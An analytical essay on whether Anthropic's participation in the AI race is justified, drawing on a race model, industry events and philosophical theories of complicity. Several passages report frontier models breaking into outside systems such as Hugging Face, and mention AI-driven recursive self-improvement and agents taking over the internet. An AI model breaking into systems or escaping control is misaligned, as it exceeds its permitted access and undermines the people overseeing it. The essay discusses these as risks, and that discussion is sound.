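| Number of teams | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability | Chance of disaster if teams know their own, or everyone's |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

Extra teams make the race more dangerous here because each team is less likely to win, so it expects to suffer less from its own carelessness but gains as much as before by cutting corners. Less enmity makes the race safer. If enmity (*e*) falls to 0.5 and no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the risk falls from 67% to 33% with three teams and from 50% to zero with two.

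The rule about the number of teams has an exception. If teams know only their own capabilities and ability matters a lot, adding teams makes the race safer. With *e* at 0.5 and μ at 6, the risk is about 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this version, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

When every team's capability is public, the most capable team wins, and its level of safety is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, which measures how much the teams dread each other's success. At that level, the second team could still overtake it by taking even less care, but the extra danger would cancel out what it gained by winning. The leader can therefore be only as careful as its lead allows, and the same lead allows less care when the teams dread each other's success more. If Coxon and Zarkesh are right that people at Anthropic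 think too badly of OpenAI, that suspicion is itself a source of danger.

### Adding a careful team

The model gives every team the same enmity, so it doesn't include a firm that is more careful than its rivals, but its rules can show what would happen if one joined. Suppose two ordinary teams, with μ and *e* both at 1 and neither knowing any team's capabilities, are joined by a third that always takes every precaution. The third team would win only about one race in 27, because its caution slows it down. The other two, now slightly less likely to win, would cut their safety from 0.50 to about 0.48. The careful team's occasional wins and its rivals' lower safety almost cancel out, so the chance of disaster stays at about 50%.

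To make much difference, the careful team would have to be far more capable than the others or change how the others behave. Amodei hopes to do both, by staying in front and by getting other companies to copy Anthropic's safety practices. The model doesn't let practices spread between teams or include research that makes precautions easier to take. It also doesn't represent time, so a new team can affect who wins but cannot make the race end sooner. It therefore leaves out both effects that Amodei's case depends on.

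Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications. Real teams would differ in how hostile they were to each other, have only a vague idea of each other's capabilities, be unsure how safe their own systems were, and respond to each other over time. The model gives a good reason to worry about an extra competitor, but whether Anthropic has done more good than harm depends on how it has affected its rivals.

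### Whether Anthropic made its rivals safer or faster

The best public evidence that safety practices spread is that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies soon after Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Anthropic can't take all the credit, because the British government had asked leading companies to describe such policies before its AI safety summit, although Anthropic had been promoting the idea to officials. But rivals can also copy bad examples, and Anthropic has since weakened its own policy.

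Other evidence shows that Anthropic has exercised restraint, but not that this influenced anyone else. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October Amodei defended the race to the top by saying that the company had held back a model called Mythos for four months and turned away firms under Chinese control. Both decisions may have cost it money. But holding back a release doesn't necessarily slow research, because the company can still use the model to build the next one.

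OpenAI also showed some restraint in September, when it delayed its Astra model to strengthen the safeguards, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). Anthropic may have influenced that decision, but OpenAI already had enough reason to delay because its own models had broken into Hugging Face that summer.

Critics say Anthropic's founders began speeding up the field while they were at OpenAI. Amodei co-led the team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3, and several of his future co-founders worked on those models. In January 2020, some of them published the paper on scaling laws, which gave every competitor a reason to build larger models. Critics say no other company was then ready to train language models on that scale, and that without this work, a product like ChatGPT would have arrived years later. Google had invented the transformer, the design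 these models use, but the critics say its executives made it a priority only after ChatGPT appeared.

Nobody can know how long Google would have waited, and closing Anthropic now wouldn't undo the speed-up. But the history weakens the excuse that others would build AI anyway. If the critics are right, others were less likely to do so when the founders began scaling up models than they are now, partly because of what the founders did.

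Anthropic's effect on the pace of AI development since 2021 is harder to measure. Zarkesh left partly because of a loss of confidence "that the world was better off because Anthropic existed", but does not estimate the effect. Amodei's concession that being ahead accelerates the field is stronger evidence, because he has an incentive to play it down.

The practices that rivals have copied from Anthropic mostly help to test and contain present models, which may do little to make superintelligence safe, while the added speed shortens the time left to learn how to do that. If Hubinger is right that nobody yet has a plan for aligning superintelligence, Anthropic has probably done more to bring it closer than to make it safe. Amodei could still prove right overall if the company finds a method that works and its rivals adopt it, or if it uses its position to get everyone to slow down.

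### How much of a lead there is

CA23 thinks Anthropic plans to race ahead and then pause for alignment research, and expects it to finish with a "pivotal act", a single drastic step to end the danger from everyone else's AI. The pause could last only as long as the company's lead, which CA23 estimates at less than a month.

Recent test results make that estimate look reasonable. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into a single index, reported a record score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 soon after its release on 9 November 2026. By 17 November, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Both companies have stronger models they haven't released, so Anthropic's true lead could be longer, but it would have to be much longer to provide the year or two that Amodei wants.

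China seems to be further behind. Constantin (2026), in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*, reports that President Trump put the American lead at about a year, which he said is "considered a lot". Trump wanted to keep that lead and said he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction. But if his estimate is right, American companies could slow down together for several months without China overtaking them. Anthropic has no time to pause because of competition from other American companies, which would find it easier to reach an agreement with one another than with China.

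### Whether a joint slowdown is possible

Elon Musk responded to Amodei's September proposal by posting "Dario is right", and Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing down, according to Gibson. Neither statement was a commitment, and both men may have wanted to sound responsible at a time of public alarm.

On 29 September, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Neither measure limits how fast a company can improve its models. Auditors could be useful if such a limit is set later, because companies would want to check that their rivals were keeping to it.

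The race model suggests that it could be dangerous to let auditors share too much before there is an agreement, because the more teams know about each other's capabilities, the more tempted they may be to cut corners when a rival is close. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. OpenAI's decision to publish its perplexity losses, which Zarkesh called an olive branch, could help or harm depending on whether its rivals respond with an offer of their own.

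A joint slowdown among American companies now looks possible but not likely. The earlier example with invented numbers can take account of that. In it, the risk of catastrophe was 1% if every company stopped, 20% if the rivals raced without the careful firm, and 18% if the firm joined them. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a joint stop if the firm joins, and a 15% chance if it stays out. The expected risk is then:

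- if it joins, 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 18% = 17.15%;
- if it stays out, 0.15 × 1% + 0.85 × 20% = 17.15%.

The firm's safety work reduces the risk by exactly as much as staying out would by making a joint stop more likely. If staying out raised the chance of a joint stop any further, it would be the safer choice.

| Chance of a joint stop if the firm joins | Chance if it stays out | Risk if it joins | Risk if it stays out |
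|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 17.15% | 17.15% |
| 5% | 20% | 17.15% | 16.20% |
| 15% | 5% | 15.45% | 19.05% |

In the last row, the firm can do more for an agreement from inside the race, and joining is much safer than staying out. This could justify joining even if the firm made the race itself more dangerous. If the firm's speed increased the risk to 21%, joining would still be safer as long as it raised the chance of a joint stop from 5% to more than 9.75%.

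When a joint stop is already fairly likely, the firm needs less influence over that outcome to justify staying out of the race, because its own safety work only helps if the race continues. If the chance of a stop were 50% with the firm in the race, raising it by just over 5 percentage points would be enough to make staying out safer.

Anthropic may be able to do more for an agreement by staying in the race. A company that has left has no slowdown to offer, and Musk and Altman were responding to a competitor who proposed one. But each additional company in the race is another that must agree and that the others must check. Anthropic's influence also does little good if the company doesn't use it, which is why the weak draft bill it showed to congressional offices matters. Since September, the case for staying in the race to secure an agreement has looked better than the case for staying in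 to win, but it depends on Anthropic being willing to give up its lead.

### Choosing for everyone who reasons alike

So far, each person or firm has asked what would change if they alone acted differently. People have long objected, "What if everyone did it?" Glover doesn't find this objection much help. He cites David Lyons, who argued that once the act is fully described, asking about everyone gives the same answer as asking about one person. In the scientist's case, if everyone took a weapons job that someone equally qualified would otherwise take, the same research would get done.

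Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic, has discussed a newer version of the objection. Critics often ask why he invests in AI if he is so worried about it. He replied in an online discussion that they usually assume, wrongly, that AI would have come much more slowly without his money. But he accepted that the criticism was fair under functional decision theory, which says you should choose as if you were deciding what everyone who reasons the same way will do. He mentioned that Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for work on related theories, had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic.

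Suppose ten worried investors each put money into a company because the other nine would fund it anyway. Together they pay for the whole company, though each believes his own share made no difference. If they decided as a group, they could no longer say that their money made no difference. But Tallinn thinks Anthropic's founders could easily have raised money from ordinary venture capitalists, who mostly don't share his fears. If he is right, Anthropic would have been funded even if every worried investor had refused. Tallinn also said that investing gives him more to spend on AI safety, and that this spending matters most if AI advances quickly.

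The argument is stronger for staff. Anthropic could probably replace one worried researcher, but it would struggle to replace the many employees who, according to Marks, desperately want to slow down. If they reason alike, each should ask what would happen if they all left, or all refused to work on the next training run. Either might slow Anthropic considerably. Whether it would slow the race depends on how many people at OpenAI and Google reason the same way.

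Dai did not accept the theory Tallinn had used to explain his refusal. He said he was too confused about how to apply such theories in practice, and his best guess was that people's decisions are hardly linked in the way the theories require. He had turned the investment down mainly because he didn't want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans or take part in something he thought increased the risk of extinction. He also feared that owning a share of the company would bias him in its favour. None of these reasons depended on whether Anthropic could get the money elsewhere.

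## Blaming the industry or blaming the firm

Within five days of Coxon's resignation, Dario Amodei discussed it with Anderson Cooper on CNN. He said he "agrees more than he disagrees" with Coxon, according to Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?* (2026). But he insisted that Anthropic was not Coxon's main target instead of directly answering Cooper's question about extinction. Soares, posting as So8res, writes that Coxon disavowed this claim almost immediately.

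If Amodei was right about whom Coxon was criticizing, he could accept nearly everything Coxon said without admitting any fault. The warning is about AI in general, and the charge of irresponsibility would apply mostly to OpenAI or to the industry as a whole. But if Coxon meant Anthropic as much as anyone, Amodei still has to say whether he accepts the charge.

### What Coxon said about Anthropic

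*The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces Coxon's opening post, which did not rank the two companies. Amodei's reading has more support elsewhere. Coxon thought people at Anthropic understood the stakes better than people at OpenAI, and he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors.

Those remarks are favorable to Anthropic's staff and its conduct so far, but they are not a retraction of the charge. One even makes the charge worse, because knowing about a danger removes the excuse of ignorance, as it would for a driver who stays on the road knowing that her brakes are failing.

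A week after resigning, Coxon answered questions on X and was much harder on Anthropic. According to the Chinese news site Ifeng, which cited Business Insider, he accused the company of largely provoking the latest race towards recursive self-improvement because its leaders believed such a race was inevitable. He said Anthropic was pushing so hard that OpenAI had to drop its video generator Sora and other side projects. He also thought Anthropic's leaders were too suspicious of the Chinese and American governments to believe negotiation could work. By his account, Anthropic did more than OpenAI to start the part of the race that Hubinger fears most, even though it takes the danger more seriously.

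Coxon worked at both companies and may have seen some of this happen. But he was describing other people's motives, and companies drop products for many reasons, including cost. The political scientist Ian Bremmer replied to his thread that it was surprising to reach so definite a conclusion after "six weeks on the job". Coxon had actually been in the job for four months, which is still a short time to learn what a company's leaders believe, though even outsiders can see that Anthropic has been competing hard.

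Amodei told CNN that if Anthropic went too slowly, the wrong people would control the technology, which would also make a disaster much more likely. Coxon rejects both the prediction and this way of reasoning. He said the leaders were relying on consequentialism, the view that only results make an act right or wrong. He said that someone who thinks a race is inevitable should still stay out of it. So more evidence about OpenAI or China might not lead the two men to agree.

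### When an industry is at fault

Amodei has said that "for too long the industry lied" about AI's risks, a remark CBS News used as the headline of its September interview. It is hard to tell whether he was including his own company, Anthropic. He has some reason to leave it out, because it published its fears of catastrophe in 2023. But Coxon said senior people at both companies softened their fears for the press.

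A group can have a fault that none of its members has. For example, an industry may have too many companies or lack a common system for reporting accidents, and it would be unfair to blame any one company for either. Lying is different, because an industry can lie only if specific people at its companies say things they know to be false.

The companies in a race also help create it. When one starts training a model sooner than planned, buys more chips or cuts a month from testing, its rivals respond. Anthropic makes some of these decisions. If Coxon is right about Sora, OpenAI's managers treated Anthropic's speed as something they had to accept, just as Anthropic's managers treat OpenAI's. Keeping up with speeding traffic may excuse a driver for speeding, but not for making others go faster, which is what Coxon accuses Anthropic of doing.

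A company risks very little by blaming its industry. CNA's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* (2026) reports that Altman and Musk quickly endorsed Amodei's assessment. The heads of three competing companies could all agree that the industry was going too fast because none of them had to say that his own company was. If each meant the other two, they could keep agreeing indefinitely without any of them slowing down.

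In his September essay, Amodei wrote that it would be a mistake to dismiss the Hugging Face break-in as one company's failure. He acknowledged similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic, and said every frontier developer should act as if the break-in had happened to it.

Anthropic did not always meet this standard. In October, Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, published nine criticisms of the company, which Mowshowitz reproduces with Amodei's answers. One is about a letter to Congress in which Anthropic attributed its own models' break-ins to "misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". The company later retreated from this explanation, and Amodei agreed that it could have handled the matter better.

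### Four claims about the firm

Much of the argument about Anthropic mixes up four claims:

- The race traps the firm, which cannot slow down much alone without losing its place.
- The firm helps to cause the race.
- The firm behaves better than its rivals.
- The firm has a duty to change the conditions that produce the race.

All four claims can be true at once, as they can for someone at a crowded party. She has to raise her voice to be heard, which makes the room louder and pushes others to shout. She may still be quieter than most of the room, and if she is the host, she ought to turn the music down.

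People often answer one claim about a firm with a different one. A critic says that Anthropic provoked a race, and a defender replies that Anthropic's models misbehave less than OpenAI's, but both could be right. Likewise, proving that Anthropic sped up the field doesn't prove that it could have gone slower without making things worse.

The claims do affect each other's strength. A company that helped start the race has a weaker excuse for being in it and a stronger duty to help everyone get out. This is why Coxon's remark about inevitability matters. If Anthropic sped up because it expected its rivals to, and they then sped up in response, its expectation helped cause the race.

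Being better than its rivals does not make Anthropic responsible, either. If every restaurant on a street is poisoning its customers, the one with the cleanest kitchen should still close. A company is responsible only if it meets some minimum standard, which it could fail to meet even while doing better than everyone else. Coxon's minimum was "extraordinary confidence", and a favorable comparison with OpenAI does not show that Anthropic has met it.

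The comparison depends on which harms one counts. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, says Anthropic has fallen short since its first safety policy. She thinks the company has concentrated on possible future catastrophes and neglected harm from present systems, such as ordinary chatbot errors. Criminals have also used Claude for fraud and in attempts to write malware. Someone who shares Coxon's fears will probably care more about the catastrophes, but Anthropic's record on those would not answer Khlaaf's criticism.

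### Would the firm act differently if it meant what it said?

In November 2025 Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic, published a long list of the company's broken promises and changes of position. *What could be more topical on the EAF* quotes his summary, in which he accused Anthropic's leaders of deceiving people, moving steadily towards OpenAI's positions, and lobbying to weaken or kill useful regulation. He thought well of the staff culture but found it "very unclear what they would do when it matters most", and urged the staff to demand answers from the leadership.

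One reader agreed that Samin had found evidence of shady behaviour and that somebody should collect it in one place, but thought he had presented it uncharitably. The reader argued that leaders sometimes have to change their minds, and that "untrustworthy" means little unless the critic says whether the comparison is with other AI companies, companies in general or a stated standard. Samin answered that a blunt conclusion can still be accurate, and asked for examples of anything unfair. The first reader also questioned a claim that Anthropic was as focused on commerce as OpenAI, which one could check only by comparing such things as staff numbers, computing power and executives' time. Another reader saw no need to discuss motives, and argued that if a company has gone back on explicit statements, outsiders can already ask whether it will keep the next ones when it has a reason not to.

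It is fair to ask for a standard, and one follows from Anthropic's own criticism of the industry. A company that sincerely believed competition was pushing every developer to go dangerously fast might not slow down alone, since it could expect to be overtaken. But it would want strict laws that bound everyone, because they would let it slow down without falling behind. It would offer its rivals limits they could check. It would also be slow to give up promises it had made under less pressure, because it would know that pressure distorts judgement.

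Some conduct is weak evidence about whether a company is sincere, because sincere and insincere companies would both engage in it. Suppose someone is 50% confident that Anthropic is sincere. They think a sincere company would keep training stronger models nine times in ten, and an insincere one always would. Seeing Anthropic do so should lower their confidence only to about 47%. Now suppose a sincere company would circulate a weak safety bill one time in five, and an insincere one three times in five. Seeing the weak bill should lower their confidence from 50% to 25%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a few telling examples are better evidence than a long list of things any AI company would do.

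### The promise to stop

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy that had required it to slow down or stop, even if other companies did not, when it could not give enough assurance about the risks of its models. Khlaaf thought the company was shedding a "veneer of safety" that it had used for marketing. Amodei, answering Calvin, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

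The case for flexibility is serious. Anthropic wrote the first version in 2023, when nobody knew what the models of 2026 would be like, and a rigid rule might require a halt when halting would only help a more careless competitor. But a company that worries about competitive pressure also has a special reason to want rigid rules, because it is most likely to persuade itself that the risks are acceptable when a rival is close behind. A promise to stop if rivals at the same level also stopped would address much of the worry about halting alone, and those rivals could still hold the company to it.

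Amodei still promises to stop if Anthropic ever comes to believe that AI cannot be built safely. This is weaker than the old policy, which required the company to stop if it could not provide enough assurance of safety. Now its leaders can continue despite doubts unless they become convinced of the danger, which is a large change for a technology that nobody yet knows how to align.

Calvin also complains that Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework", which supplements the policy, is weaker than the policy and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Internal deployment is a company's use of models in its own work, and recursive self-improvement would happen there, since a company can use an unreleased model to help build the next one. Amodei again gave flexibility as the reason.

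The policy change counts against Anthropic, though it came seven months before Amodei called on the industry to slow down. Because he now thinks the danger is more urgent, one would expect the company to reconsider the rule it dropped.

### What the pacing essays commit Anthropic to

Only one of the three steps in Amodei's September plan binds Anthropic no matter what anyone else does, though he hopes to formalise the voluntary measures he described in November.

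| Proposal | What Anthropic does alone | What waits on others |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with access like an employee's | Promised this in September and had begun working with evaluators by November | Governments requiring rivals to do the same |
| Common safety standards and limits on pace in democratic countries | Some voluntary first steps | Agreement among companies, with government support |
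| Coordination with authoritarian governments | Nothing binding | Agreement between governments, and a way to verify it |

The evaluators are to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training methods and its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. They don't slow anything down themselves, but they are a sensible first step for a company that wants enforceable limits. Anthropic is also giving outsiders a chance to find things that embarrass it. Of its recent decisions, bringing in the evaluators is the best evidence that Amodei means what he says about the industry.

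AI companies also have a legitimate reason to wait before agreeing on limits. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals about what they produce, an obstacle Anthropic cannot remove alone, and Amodei says some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult without help from governments.

His conditions have become easier to meet, too. In June he told Good Morning America that every relevant player, including geopolitical adversaries, would have to agree to a pause that others could verify, though "we should be willing to at least try". By September he was proposing that companies in democratic countries agree on limits among themselves, and he said the steps did not have to happen in strict order. He was now asking for a slower pace, which is easier to accept than a pause, but someone who wanted China as a permanent excuse would have kept insisting that China agree first.

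The plan does not yet require Anthropic to give up much. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead. That is a good way to persuade rivals, and one can sincerely prefer a plan that requires less sacrifice. But supporting such a plan reveals little about what Anthropic would do if rivals refused to sign unless it gave up some of its lead.

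### The draft bill

Competition is a weaker explanation for Anthropic's draft federal bill. A strict federal law would also bind OpenAI and Google, so Anthropic could support one without falling behind them.

Critics objected mainly to three parts of the draft. Some provisions would have overridden state laws, and Calvin thought some of the language was meant to prevent states from blocking dangerous AI systems. The draft would also have let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and poor safeguards, but critics thought the department would have to prove too much. They also thought its thresholds for serious risk were too high.

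Cimino answered each point in the statement that Mowshowitz quotes:

- On state laws, he said that Congress should override them only with a very strong federal standard, and that the company would revise the draft to make clearer what states could still do. He also explained that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any law that did not limit regulation somewhere.
- On blocking models, he said that a power this large needs protection against abuse, and that courts should be able to act as quickly as they do over urgent workplace or chemical dangers.
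- On thresholds, he said that Anthropic had copied them from California law and that it was probably time to look at them again.

The political explanation is the best of these. A company that wants a law needs votes for it, and an imperfect bill may be the only one that can pass. But Mowshowitz thinks the draft was a poor starting point for bargaining, and that the comparison with workplace safety fails. An unsafe factory does limited harm while a court considers the evidence, whereas a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He wants the government to block a dangerous model at once and let the company challenge the order afterwards.

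On that last point, Anthropic's own account of the danger supports its critic. If Amodei is right that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within a year, a government might have very little time to act. A company that believed this would worry about officials abusing their power, but even more about a court acting too late.

Anthropic then moved toward its critics' position. Amodei said the company could have handled the bill better, and in November he proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The company also has a better record on state law than Samin's summary suggests. Amodei says it played a key part in passing SB 53, California's AI safety law, when supporting regulation was politically risky, and that it argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. Anthropic seems to want regulation but to ask for too little until it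 is criticized.

### Training stronger models

The MisAnthropic Statement accuses Anthropic of warning about recursively self-improving AI while racing to build it first. In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, announces that it has signed the statement and calls the attempt to build such AI reckless.

Amodei has a partial answer. In September he said that pacing "does not mean halting model training", so Anthropic does not contradict him by training another model. The decisions that Calvin criticises include $500 billion in deals for computing power and a team to design the company's own chips. Amodei calls these ordinary business and points out that they came before his call for a slower pace. This defence is reasonable but limited. A company can sign a contract for chips and later decide to slow down, and it can use the chips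 for safety research.

Amodei gives the same answer to two of Calvin's other complaints, but it is much less convincing there. Calvin says that Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks, and that the company uses enormous amounts of computing power to speed up its own research. This is the early stage of recursive self-improvement, which Amodei said in September must be "pursued very carefully, if at all". Such work may be normal for a frontier developer, but Amodei argued in his essay that what these companies normally do had become too dangerous.

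His proposed speed limits are meant to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, so they would still allow a good deal of partial self-improvement. Anthropic can defend this because it also hopes to use AI for alignment research. Whether the distinction is meaningful depends on how the company defines "full" and whether an outside evaluator can tell when it has crossed that threshold.

Calvin also objects to Anthropic's comment, after the White House Accord, that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei included this among the things Anthropic could have handled better, and his November essay takes a milder view. The original comment is still worth remembering, because if every company believed it, none could agree to let another get ahead, and no limit on the pace would last.

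### What the sacrifices prove

Amodei's main reply to Calvin is that Anthropic's costly decisions in favour of safety over the past year far outweigh the ones on Calvin's list. Besides SB 53, the delay to Mythos and the refusal to sell to companies based in China, he mentions aggressive filters against biological weapons, support for export controls, and a gift of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were expensive, but he thinks Anthropic had to make several of them for other reasons.

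The items on Amodei's list are good evidence that Anthropic is willing to lose money for safety, and probably that it behaves better than most of its rivals. But few of them have much to do with the race between American companies. A filter that stops someone from making a pathogen protects the public from today's models without giving anyone more time to align the next ones. Export controls may slow China, but they don't slow OpenAI or Anthropic. So a critic can accept the whole list and still say that Anthropic is helping to drive the race.

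The list also weakens the claim that the race leaves the company unable to slow down. Anthropic made these sacrifices and was still at or near the front in November. It had more room to go slower than a company that would lose everything by falling a few weeks behind, though that doesn't prove it could have paused its research.

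## Complicity, consent and the right to criticise

Suppose Anthropic does lower the total risk from AI, because without it rivals would build the same systems less carefully. People who judge acts only by their results would then have no grounds to object. Coxon would still object, since he thinks someone who believes a race is inevitable should stay out of it anyway. He needs a reason why taking part could be wrong even if it makes everyone safer.

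### George's job offer

Bernard Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, looked for such a reason in the story of George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. George is in poor health and has small children, and his wife has to work to support them all, which strains the family. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, and the older man isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on whatever George does. He is making the offer partly to keep out the man who would otherwise get the job, who has no scruples and would push the research harder.

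Utilitarians, who think people should do whatever produces the most happiness overall, have to tell George to accept. Williams thinks this is wrong because it makes George as responsible for what his rival would do as for what he does himself, so the rival's plans determine how George should live. George's opposition to these weapons may be one of the commitments he has built his life around. Williams argues that it is absurd to expect him to drop it whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would produce more happiness. He calls this an attack on George's integrity, meaning the connection between a person's actions and his deepest convictions.

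A utilitarian can reply that George is being squeamish. If the keener man develops a weapon that kills thousands, George's clear conscience won't help them. Williams answers that the utilitarian is treating George's revulsion as an unpleasant feeling to weigh against other people's lives, whereas George takes it as a sign that the job is wrong. Calling George squeamish doesn't show that he is mistaken about the job, though he may be.

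Williams did not think integrity always outweighs other considerations. In his other story, Jim, a botanist, comes across soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers. If Jim shoots one villager himself, their captain will free the other nineteen. Williams supposes that Jim should probably accept, but doesn't find this obvious.

The AI case is closer to Jim's in the size of the stakes. A firm that lowered the chance of extinction by two percentage points would save, on average, about 160 million of the people now alive. It would be hard to tell them that a researcher's integrity mattered more. But the villagers understand Jim's choice and beg him to accept, while the people at risk from AI have not asked Anthropic to do anything similar.

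What integrity requires also depends on the person. An alignment researcher who has spent her career trying to prevent an AI disaster might betray her deepest commitment by leaving. Coxon's job was to make models more capable while he believed that nobody should be doing so under these conditions, so his position is much closer to George's. Amodei believes AI can be built safely and will do enormous good, so he doesn't face George's conflict. Williams's argument can therefore support Coxon's resignation without implying that his colleagues should follow him.

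George also knows who his rival is, because the older chemist has told him, whereas AI developers rely on a vaguer belief that someone worse would take their place. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race because he thought it would happen without him. Amodei fears that the wrong people will control the technology if Anthropic goes too slowly. If every developer thinks it is keeping out a more reckless one, at least one of them is wrong.

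### Doing one's part

Williams explains why somebody might refuse to take part, but a critic of those who accept needs to show what they did wrong if they made no difference. The philosopher Christopher Kutz tries to do this with the bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that no single airman had a noticeable effect on the firestorm. In *Complicitous Accountability*, Kutz (2010) holds all of the airmen accountable for it because each intended to take part in the raid. He argues that people are accountable for the harm they do together, "independently of the actual difference" each of them makes.

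This does not mean that every airman deserves punishment. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* suggests that he owes something more like regret, remembrance and self-scrutiny, and perhaps support for peace with Germany after the war. Something would be wrong with an airman who said he didn't care what had happened because the city would have burned without him.

Kutz's idea rests on what he calls a participatory intention, the intention to do one's part in something a group is doing. Pauer-Studer (2018), in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, illustrates it with Kutz's example of a picnic. If you buy the cheese and I buy the wine, each of us is helping to hold a picnic, not just shopping, and we can both say "we did it" afterwards. In the same way, a pretraining researcher at Anthropic is helping to build Claude, even if the company could have hired someone else.

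An alignment researcher might answer that her part is only to make Claude safe. Kutz considers a similar excuse, "I only work in the lab", from Miriam, a pacifist in a university laboratory who works on technology that the US Defense Department pays for and will probably use in weapons. Kutz argues that Miriam can't make sense of her work without referring to the department's purpose. Pauer-Studer thinks Kutz relies too much on psychology, because some people rationalise so well that they feel no tension between their beliefs and their work. She would ask instead whether a person's description of her job fits the rules and aims of the organisation that gives her the job. Similarly, a basketball player who commits a foul is still a player, unless he rejects the rules that make the game basketball.

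Some alignment researchers might describe themselves as a brake on the company. The description fits if their findings can delay or stop a model, but not if their only job is to get finished models ready for sale. Anthropic's record gives the description some support, since the company has delayed a release and a training run, but it has also dropped its promise that it would stop even if others did not.

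Kutz's argument applies only when people take part in a wrong. If Anthropic makes the world safer, the wrong may lie in the race as a whole and not in what Anthropic does. But OpenAI and Anthropic each want the other to lose, so neither intends to do its part in a shared project. Kutz's account therefore suits colleagues in one firm better than rival firms. A critic who uses it against Anthropic's staff has to find something wrong with the firm's own project, such as the danger it imposes on people who never agreed to it.

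### Training models and making them safe

If there is such a wrong, its seriousness doesn't tell us how much blame each employee deserves, and Kutz's principle does little to distinguish a pretraining researcher from an alignment researcher. In *On complicity and compromise* (2017), Chiara Lepora, of Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin offer a way to distinguish them. They define complicity as contributing to a wrong that somebody else commits. A dealer who knowingly sells a gang a car for a robbery is complicit, whereas the getaway driver helps to carry out the robbery and is one of the robbers.

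*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their 2013 book, gives their formula for how much a complicit person is to blame:

blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

- R is responsibility. It depends on whether people act voluntarily, know they are contributing, and know that what they are contributing to is wrong.
- B is the badness of the wrong.
- C is the contribution, including how essential it is, how close it comes to the harm, and whether anyone can reverse it.
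- S is how far they share the wrongdoer's purpose.

A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint has an R of zero and deserves no blame. Someone who dislikes the wrongdoer's purpose can still deserve a lot of blame, because the first half of the formula does not include S.

Lepora and Goodin also allow for people whose help turns out not to be needed. They call a contribution potentially essential if the wrong would depend on it in some circumstances but not others. A second sniper, for example, is needed only if the first one misses. A researcher who is easy to replace is in a similar position, so her contribution is less central, but she still contributes.

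The two jobs compare as follows, if the wrong is racing towards superintelligence without an adequate plan for controlling it.

| Factor | Training more capable models | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | High for anyone who accepts the warning | High for the same reason |
| Badness | The possible death of everyone | The same |
| Contribution | Direct, since the work brings superintelligence closer | Mostly indirect, and partly offset by making models safer |
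| Shared purpose | Wants more capable models, but perhaps not a race | Often wants the race to slow down |

Suppose, using invented scores between 0 and 1, that the badness is 1 and both researchers accept the warning, so each has an R of 0.9. If the pretraining researcher scores 0.5 for both contribution and shared purpose, the blame is 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90. If the alignment researcher scores 0.2 for contribution and 0.1 for shared purpose, the blame is 0.18 + 0.09 = 0.27. Another pretraining researcher has the same contribution and shared purpose scores as the first, but has never taken talk of extinction seriously, so his R is only 0.3. His blame is 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30, which is awkwardly close to the alignment researcher's, given that he does much more to speed up the race.

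Hubinger's frankness therefore counts against him in one respect, because he can't say he didn't know. But ignorance is a poor excuse for his colleagues too, since nobody at Anthropic could easily claim to have missed the warning after September 2026. Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024) point out in *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce* that, on Lepora and Goodin's account, people are also responsible if their ignorance is their own fault.

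The formula is better for showing which facts matter than for measuring guilt. Its second half doesn't include badness, so sharing a petty thief's purpose would add as much blame as sharing a murderer's, unless the score for purpose already accounts for the difference. The formula also omits any good a person's work does, and doing good is the main reason to do alignment research.

Alignment research can contribute to the race by making the company look trustworthy. Lepora and Goodin count keeping bad company, or even forgiving it, as complicity only when it encourages further harm. There is some evidence of this in Anthropic's case. The company's reputation for safety helped attract Coxon, who then worked on making its models more capable, and Amodei says it has attracted others too. Safety work can also help the company commercially, since customers prefer models that do what they intend.

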